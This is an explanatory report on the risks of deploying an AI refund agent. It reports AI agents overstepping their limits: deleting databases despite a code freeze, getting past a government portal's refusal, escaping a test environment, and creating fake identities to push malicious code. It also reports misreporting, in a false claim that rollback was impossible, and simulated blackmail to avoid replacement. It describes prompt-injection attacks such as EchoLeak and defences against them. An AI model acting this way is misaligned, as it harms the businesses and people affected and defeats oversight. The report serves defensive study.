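METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and the people who set the times lacked the background knowledge an employee has, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent can take over two days of an employee's work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automated tests. It also counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. By the same logic, 200 lamp complaints are 200 short tasks, and a longer time horizon is little evidence of how many of them an agent would get right.

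### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid work in software and other fields. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers, including building plans, product videos, 3D models, data analysis and web applications. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each.

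An agent must complete each project from start to finish, and people then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. Human evaluation makes sense here because no simple program can decide whether a client would accept a video. Pan and colleagues found that human evaluation is widespread among companies too.

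Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* described the results as "near the floor" when it appeared in October 2025. The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* gives the first scores below, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the later ones. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
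|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | About 39 |

The three original agents were only two projects apart, so their ranking meant little. The rise to Fable 5's score by July 2026 (date from Import AI, 2026) is much too large to be chance. It took about nine months, and statements that agents fail at 97% of remote work are now out of date. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional standard on about five projects in six.

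These results are hard to apply to a refund. The projects are much longer, many depend on visual quality, and a client can reject a bad drawing before it does any harm. An agent that couldn't design a building might still handle returns very well. The index also measures only whether the work is good enough, so it doesn't show whether the agent would do as well on a second try.

Even a very high score would not show how much of a job an agent could take over. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to go along with practical usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, whereas projects in these benchmarks already have that written down.

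### Running the shop's own tests more than once

None of these benchmarks contains the shop's own policy or customers, so the shop's best evidence is still the 150 past complaints in the refund worker's configuration. Running each complaint five times in a copy of the shop's system, where no real money moves, would take 750 runs and cost $375 at the earlier price of $0.50 a run.

| Result in five runs | Likely cause | What the shop can do |
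|---|---|---|
| Always fails | A missing rule, tool or piece of information | Correct the configuration, or send this kind of complaint to a clerk |
| Sometimes fails | An unclear rule, or a decision the model makes differently each time | Rewrite the rule, or add a check in code |
| Never fails | The agent can probably handle this complaint | Reword it and test it again |

Testing 30 complaints five times each is no substitute for testing 150 different ones. If the agent performs consistently, the four extra runs of each complaint add no information, and the shop learns nothing about the 120 complaints it left out. The shop should therefore test as many kinds of complaint as it can before repeating any. Repeated runs are most useful for complaints that end in a payment, where even one failure in five would be too many.

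## Mistaken and unauthorised actions

If the refund agent handles 149 of the shop's 150 test complaints correctly, the score doesn't show how it failed the other one. It may have left a ticket open, sent $80 to a stranger or done something nobody authorised. Since 2025, agents have deleted companies' databases, read non-public files on a government website and tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code, all without an outsider directing them.

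### Three failures that look alike in a log

Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent called `issue_refund` for 8000 cents and the provider paid. At least three different failures can produce that log entry.

| Failure | Example | What the shop needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake within the agent's authority | A customer has two orders for the same lamp, and the agent refunds the wrong one | Her message and both orders |
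| An action outside its authority because the limit was unclear or missed | A customer has two accounts, and the agent pays $80 to each. The limit is $100 "per customer", but nobody said whether two accounts count as one | The rule, and what the shop meant by it |
| An action outside its authority although someone stated the limit | A clerk has told the agent to pay no refunds until Monday, and it pays one on Saturday | The clerk's instruction, and evidence that the model received it |

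An agent's authority is what the shop has permitted it to do, which can differ from its access, meaning what the software allows it to do. The agent had access in all three examples, since the provider wouldn't have paid otherwise.

The shop has to fix each failure differently. A check that compares the order with the complaint would catch the wrong lamp, and a clearer definition of "customer" would resolve the confusion over the two accounts. But if the agent ignored an instruction it had received, writing the instruction again probably won't help much. The fix also depends on whether the instruction was still in the context window, because the agent would miss even a clearly stated limit if a summary had dropped the clerk's message.

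Users of the hosting company Railway have reported examples of the first two failures on its forum. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a user describes asking an agent to set up a new program with its own database. The agent created the database but connected the program to the existing one, which overwrote the user's data. The agent had permission to do the job but did it wrongly. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking an agent to analyse a connection error, and says it then deleted the database and set up an empty one. A request for analysis doesn't normally include permission to delete anything, but it doesn't forbid deletion either. Both accounts come only from the users.

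### Why the same error does more damage than in a draft

An agent's mistake can be harder to correct than a bad draft because the agent may finish the damage before anyone can react. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation against Claude Code that works out to about 466 deletions a second. At that rate, even someone watching and ready to stop the agent would have lost thousands of files.

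An agent can also repeat an error across many cases. Suppose it misreads the policy and wrongly refunds all 200 broken lamps, at a cost of $16,000. If a clerk checks one in 20 refunds at random, the agent will have paid out $1,600 on average by the time the clerk sees one. If the agent had only written drafts for the clerk to review, the clerk would have seen the problem in the first complaint.

Undoing the damage often depends on having copies the agent couldn't reach. In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Tom's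 Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a television production that apparently couldn't recover its work. It lost a finished season, so the show couldn't air.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using Replit, a platform whose agent writes programs from a user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted his live production database during the freeze.

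The agent's messages afterwards described a "catastrophic failure of judgment". According to Tom's Hardware, it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage 95 out of 100. These messages are poor evidence of why the agent deleted anything, because a model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation just as it generates any other text.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback did work. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

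Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the most important change, because Lemkin's code freeze was only a written instruction and the agent could still access the live data.

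Most of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. Masad confirmed the deletion in his reply, but exactly what was in the agent's context window at the time remains unclear. The case still fits the pattern of an agent crossing a stated limit better than that of an agent crossing an unclear one. Rabanser and colleagues mention another example, in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking the user for confirmation, as it should have.

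### A car-rental database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026 the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in a single call to Railway, which hosted both.

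The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* describes an incident that took nine seconds. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which allowed more than PocketOS had realised. The Verge advises caution because part of this account comes from the chatbot itself. On the available evidence, the cause looks like a missing limit on access, since the agent's task concerned the test copy but it could also reach the live data.

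The deletion disrupted PocketOS and its rental customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway already kept data deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not data deleted through its programming interface, so a person using the dashboard had protection that an agent lacked. Railway has since extended the delay to the interface, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post.

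### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

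The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The portal held aggregated statistics, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Officials described the agent's contact with three other government websites as authorised access to public information, though Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

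OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past evaluation and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

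Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in late September. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

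Nobody has published the agent's full instructions, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI had told it to stay out of restricted systems. But the portal rejected the agent's request before the agent got around the refusal, so a website's owner can state a limit even when the agent's operator hasn't. If the shop's agent uses a courier's website, the courier's rules likewise apply there, even if they aren't in the refund worker's configuration.

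WorkOS, a smaller company that sells login software to other businesses, had a similar experience in October, when it found that an outsider's agent had copied records from an internal sales and support tool. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists business contact details, account histories and excerpts from customer conversations among the exposed data. A security researcher came forward, said that the agent had escaped its test environment during a benchmark, and confirmed deleting the data. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which supports the claim that this agent made the requests but doesn't show what happened inside the test environment.

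WorkOS blames four gaps in its own protection, including slow detection. The agent first reached the tool on 25 October, but the company didn't notice until 30 October, when an employee saw unusually high use of a connected system. The bulk copying had already ended by then.

### What happened in the AI Security Institute's tests

Test results, unlike news reports, include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went outside the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026.

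| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The Institute found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

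The Institute ran the tests under unusual conditions. It had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It hadn't told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. None of the agents broke out of the isolated test environment, since the internet connection was part of the set-up.

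The counts in the table can't support a precise comparison, although Mythos 5 appears far more likely to overstep than the other models. Its 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left, so the runs weren't independent. The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that overstepped in about 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would still have roughly a one-in-eight chance of completing nine independent runs without overstepping.

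The agents may have taken some of these actions because they misidentified their targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 took two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and web addresses. The Institute can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise has misjudged its limits rather than knowingly ignored them, but the person receives the same malicious message either way.

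Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had wondered whether reports of agents "going rogue" were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That suspicion is fair when a company publicises its own model's dangerous abilities, but it is less convincing here because the Institute is a government body that sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate.

### Simulated blackmail and the problem with contrived scenarios

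Before these incidents, the best-known evidence of unauthorised behaviour came from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In its simulated workplaces, where the people and companies were fictional, models facing replacement blackmailed people without being told to.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, who work or worked at the AI Security Institute, cite earlier criticism that such studies were anecdotal and lacked clear hypotheses and proper controls. They add that researchers often have to adjust a scenario until the behaviour appears, as Lynch and colleagues did openly.

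Adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves can lead researchers to false explanations. Suppose they threaten a model with replacement, keep changing the scenario until it misbehaves, and then find that it misbehaves less when they remove the threat. This does not establish that the model wanted to preserve itself, because they selected the original scenario when it happened to produce a high rate of misbehaviour, and almost any change would be likely to lower that rate. The model may also be easy to manipulate, in which case a suitable scenario could bring out nearly any behaviour.

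The usual reply is that one example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Järviniemi and colleagues accept this as a purpose for such tests. One example refutes the claim that models never do such things, but it doesn't show how often they do them or why.

Their own experiment was designed to answer the question of why. They built 11 scenarios, such as an email assistant that could fail to send a message opposing a purchase, or a security analyst that could fail to report an incident. They randomly varied 12 features of each, including whether the model faced replacement, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and how independently its instructions told it to act. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models and fitted the formula

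ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>12</sub>,

where *P* is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, *b* is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Because the features vary independently, the effect of a threat can be separated from the effects of the instructions. An effect that doubles the odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, or one of 33% to 50%.

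Six of the features were strategic, meaning they would matter to a system deliberately pursuing a goal against people's wishes. The other six included general instructions and irrelevant filler text. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, though individual models varied widely.

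The behaviour was rare, and the first versions of the scenarios typically produced no cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore revised them to make it more likely, testing their changes on random combinations of features and models to limit the bias. Much of what they then observed was fairly mild compared with blackmail.

In the Institute's July runs, unlike in the simulations, an agent tried to deceive real people to finish its task, even though the challenge wasn't designed to provoke deception and there was no threat to replace the model. The example is still far from ordinary use because the conditions were permissive and the prompts were faulty.

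### How often agents do this

These incidents don't show how often agents break rules. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety risk by multiplying the share of runs that break a rule by the average severity of the violations. Incident reports contain a lot about how severe a violation can be but almost nothing about the share of runs, because nobody counts all the runs that agents make. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases of damage without an attacker. That would be one case in about 5,300 runs if they came from a million runs, or one in about 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

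OpenAI's review after the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, but calculating a breach rate would also require knowing how many breaches it found and roughly how many it missed.

Reporting is also selective. Crane's account of PocketOS reached the international press, and Railway's chief executive personally told him when the company had recovered the data. The forum user whose database an agent had overwritten got an automated reply saying that Railway doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions". Only Crane's case became widely known, though the two also differed in other ways, including the state of the backups. Ordinary mistakes are probably the most underreported. A customer who receives $80 for the wrong order may never mention it, and the shop's log will record a successful refund.

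Incident databases also repeat errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, says the deletion caused permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. A count of permanent losses based on such entries would be wrong.

The Institute's tests do include a total number of runs, and agents overstepped in about 8% of them. But the refund worker has no open internet access and its job isn't to break into anything, so its rate could be much lower and can't be estimated from the 8%. The τ-bench results on broken rules come from work more like the shop's, but they cover only a small set of airline tasks.

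The cases show that it is unsafe to assume an agent will follow an instruction. Replit's agent had write access to live data and used it despite being told not to. The shop has reason not to rely on the instruction "pay no refunds until Monday" as its only protection, even without knowing how common such failures are.

### Why agents overstep

**Task pressure.** A hard task may lead an agent to use methods that its operator didn't intend. The Institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage "more transgressive" solutions, and faulty prompts in its tests made some tasks look nearly impossible. The Medicare and PocketOS agents also overstepped after something had blocked their work. Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because some of the Institute's agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

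**Ambiguous instructions** are the easiest explanation to support with an experiment, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that changing the instructions had some of the largest effects. This explanation fits the Institute's runs, in which the agents had no list of forbidden actions. It fits Replit much less well, unless the instruction to freeze the code was no longer in the model's context. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally. On that reading, the agents were pursuing their assigned task and had no aims of their own.

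If training rewards a model for finishing tasks and rarely penalises it for how it does so, the model may learn to treat a refusal as an obstacle. This would explain why such different agents all kept going, and it is consistent with the Institute's description of persistent pursuit of a goal. But neither the Institute nor Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation. Testing it would require training copies of the same model with different rewards and putting them in the same situations. The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models hints that something in the model matters, but that could be its ability as easily as its training.

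**Poor isolation.** Replit's development agent and the agent at PocketOS could both reach live data, and the Institute's agents could reach the whole internet. With narrower access, the same attempts would have ended in an error message. Poor isolation explains why an attempt succeeded but not why the agent made it, so it can be true alongside any of the other three explanations. It is also the only one a business can largely fix without knowing how the model works or how its developer trained it. Much depends on where the barrier is placed, since the portal in the Medicare case refused the agent's request and the refusal didn't stop it.

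## Instructions planted in material the agent reads

An outsider can steer an agent by writing instructions into something the agent will read, without breaking into any of the shop's systems. This is called *prompt injection*. The refund worker regularly reads text from strangers, because anyone can send the shop a complaint.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to how a model receives its input. The software joins everything into a single sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably weigh an instruction by its source. In the shop's loop, that sequence contains the shop's rules, the customer's message and every tool result. The layer can label the message as untrusted, but the model receives the label as more text and will probably, but not certainly, respect it.

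Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and data separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that no such safeguard works reliably for ordinary language, which has no fixed structure.

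The shop can't tell its agent to ignore every instruction in a message, because the agent is there to act on instructions like "Please refund the lamp." The customer has the authority to decide which item to complain about and whether she wants her money back, but not whether the return period applies to her. The model has to work out from the text which decisions are hers, and the same text may contain a false claim about that.

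Prompt injection may come from someone other than the user, since planted text can also arrive in a web page, a supplier's document or a courier's delivery note. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

### The same sentence in four systems

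Suppose a lamp arrived 40 days ago, outside the shop's 30-day return period. The customer's message includes a sentence telling the agent that the shop has already approved an exception. If the model treats this claim as true, the result depends on the software around the model.

| System | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Model drafts a reply for a clerk | The draft promises a refund, and the clerk sees the delivery date and deletes it |
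| Fixed workflow | Code checks the date and refuses the payment |
| Agent that is responsible for checking the policy | The agent skips the check and pays $80 |
| Agent whose payment tool checks the date itself | The tool refuses, though the agent may still promise the money |

The refund worker's configuration has the weakness in the third row. Its code limits the amount and the card, but the return period appears only in a procedure and in a separate `check_policy` tool that the model might not call. Moving the date check into `issue_refund` would fix this. A customer could still lie about the damage, as she could to a clerk.

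### Willison's three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. The refund worker meets all three conditions, although its permissions limit two of them.

| Condition | In the refund worker | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Orders, payments and the ticket | One customer's records only |
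| Untrusted content | The customer's message | None, because reading it is the job |
| A way out | `send_email` | Goes to that customer only |

A customer who plants instructions in her complaint can therefore obtain little more than her own order history. The main exception is a clerk's internal note on the ticket, which the agent could copy into its email. The limits also depend on the shop identifying customers correctly. If the shop trusts whatever email address a sender types into a form, the agent may retrieve a stranger's records.

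If the agent could instead search all orders and send messages to any address, one malicious message might be enough to extract other customers' home addresses. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. An email tool already exposes the agent to both private data and untrusted content, and a second tool that loads a web page or an image can give an attacker a way to receive that data. The two tools may never have been examined together.

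An attacker who wants to change something doesn't need a way to send data out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a booking assistant that reads a hotel's description and reserves an expensive suite when the user wanted a simple room. An email assistant might similarly delete an urgent message. Removing the refund worker's email tool would make it harder to steal data, but the agent could still make a wrongful payment.

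### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a way to extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Copilot answered employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails and files and placing them in the model's context, where an email from an outsider could appear alongside internal documents.

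The attack, named EchoLeak, could expose information from any email or file that Copilot could read for that employee. The employee didn't have to open a link. The attack worked once they asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, but the program displaying its answer automatically loaded certain outside content, and the request for that content could carry data to the attacker. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, another for external links, and a list of approved websites, but the researchers found a gap in each.

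Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims. Its patches reportedly also let organisations exclude external emails from some of Copilot's answers, though Reddy and Gujral note that this may cause Copilot to miss relevant information.

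They call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from an AI product in use. That is doubtful, because Willison lists 14 products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, in which he had seen this kind of exploit between April 2023 and February 2025. He adds that vendors usually fixed such problems by blocking the route by which data left. After such a fix, the model may be as likely as before to follow planted text.

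### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker that searches for text the model will obey. In OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which is about an 18-fold reduction in the failure rate. OpenAI says the method preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but gives no figure for this alongside the result.

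Outside testing allows a rough comparison between companies. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. It uses attacks, taken from public competitions, that try to make agents leak or destroy data or spend money. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over all scenarios. The figures come from OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, both published in September.

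| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks and different safeguards, so small differences between their results mean little. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools. The 0.0% figure is encouraging for the refund worker, which only uses tools.

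A fixed set of attacks can't show how a model would handle new ones. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier edition of the benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic had also begun testing with safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, so newer attacks may not explain the whole increase. Research from 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that many published defences failed once testers adapted their attacks to them.

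### Filtering the input

A filter can inspect material before the model acts on it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without such filters. In the coding and screen tests, an automated attacker had practised on the test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model and made ten attempts per scenario.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded, without → with filters | Scenarios with at least one success |
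|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

The filters stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger coding attacker's otherwise successful attacks. But an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because attackers don't normally practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

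The browser result also reflects a second safeguard that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* similarly reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. These results are strong evidence that the defenses work against the attacks Anthropic tried, but even if the 110 scenarios for Fable 5.1 were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios. The same article notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

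Safeguards can also interfere with one another. A separate filter passes requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A refund is unlikely to trigger this filter, but choosing a resistant model doesn't guarantee that that model will handle every request.

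Filters make an agent less useful when they block honest messages. A customer might write "ignore my last email, I'd like a refund instead", which resembles a planted instruction. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of honest complaints, clerks would get ten extra cases for every thousand of those complaints. Anthropic's results don't include how much legitimate work its filters interrupt. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade".

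### Why 0.1% may be too high

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

These are attempted attacks, and thousands of ordinary complaints may include none. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

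Real attempts aren't fully independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a screen without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, with a 17.8% chance each, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. If an identical message always had the same effect on identical agents, there would be a 0.1% chance that all of a thousand copies work, and otherwise they would all fail. The expected number of successes is one whether or not the attempts are independent.

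Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how much a successful attack could cost. In the earlier example, an undetected error costs the shop $60, so a 0.1% risk adds six cents per attempt, far less than the $1.20 for a clerk's check. If a successful attack could instead release the whole customer database, at a hypothetical cost of $500,000, the same risk would add $500 per attempt. An attacker also looks for the most valuable thing the agent can reach, while an ordinary mistake may affect something of little value. This is a reason to limit the agent's access even when nearly every attack on its model fails.

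### Designs that don't rely on the model resisting

Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though he thinks defences against specific attacks are improving quickly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose restricting what an agent can do so that untrusted text it has read can't trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to work towards this, applied here to the shop.

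| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each complaint and may return only "damaged" or "not damaged" | The answer for that complaint |
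| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The information the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before outside text reaches it | The content the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The layer deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database search | The search |

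The guarantee here comes from how the software works rather than from a measured success rate, so it holds even if the model obeys the planted text completely. If the shop uses map-reduce on 200 lamp complaints, text planted in one complaint can't change how the model reads the other 199, because no call includes more than one. But the guarantee covers only what the design restricts. If a plan includes an email, planted text can still manipulate the email's contents.

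CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses part of this weakness. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a restricted program. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts values from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy allows or denies each call based on these records.

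For a refund, the trusted request would come from the shop ("settle this complaint"), and the program might look like this:

```
claim = read_only_model(message, "item and reason")
order = find_orders(customer)

if check_policy(order, claim):
    payment = issue_refund(order, claim.item)
    send_email(customer, payment)
```

The customer's message can't add a step to this program. One policy could let `issue_refund` take the item from the message but the price and card only from the shop's records. Another could block any email containing a value the customer isn't allowed to read, such as the clerk's internal note. Separating the two models wouldn't provide these protections by itself, because planted text could still change the values passed to a correctly chosen tool.

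CaMeL doesn't change the model, so a company can use it with a model it can't retrain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the program uses a form of Python that is hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. Someone also has to write the policies, and a missing rule leaves a gap in the protection. Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES, which also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

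These designs make an agent less useful because they take away some of the model's freedom to react to what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this loss for various applications but don't measure how many tasks an agent would no longer complete. They expect an email assistant to lose little, because its sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on an email's contents. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results and decide whether to search again.

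Handling refunds is closer to the email assistant's task, since the program can follow much the same steps as the fixed workflow described earlier. An agent investigating the checkout fault can't commit to a plan in advance. If it has to read error reports that outsiders can write, the shop can let it investigate freely but give it no tools that change live systems or send information out.

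## Identity, permissions, approval and responsibility

All these safeguards depend on someone at the shop deciding what the refund agent may do, for whom, and when it must wait for approval. Those decisions limit the damage from a mistake, and they affect whether the shop can trace a wrong payment and who has to compensate for it.

### One refund through the checks

Suppose the agent refunds an $80 lamp that arrived broken. The operational layer could keep this record of the payment:

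```
AGENT        refund-worker 1.0, using its own account
ACTING FOR   The shop (owner: head of customer support)
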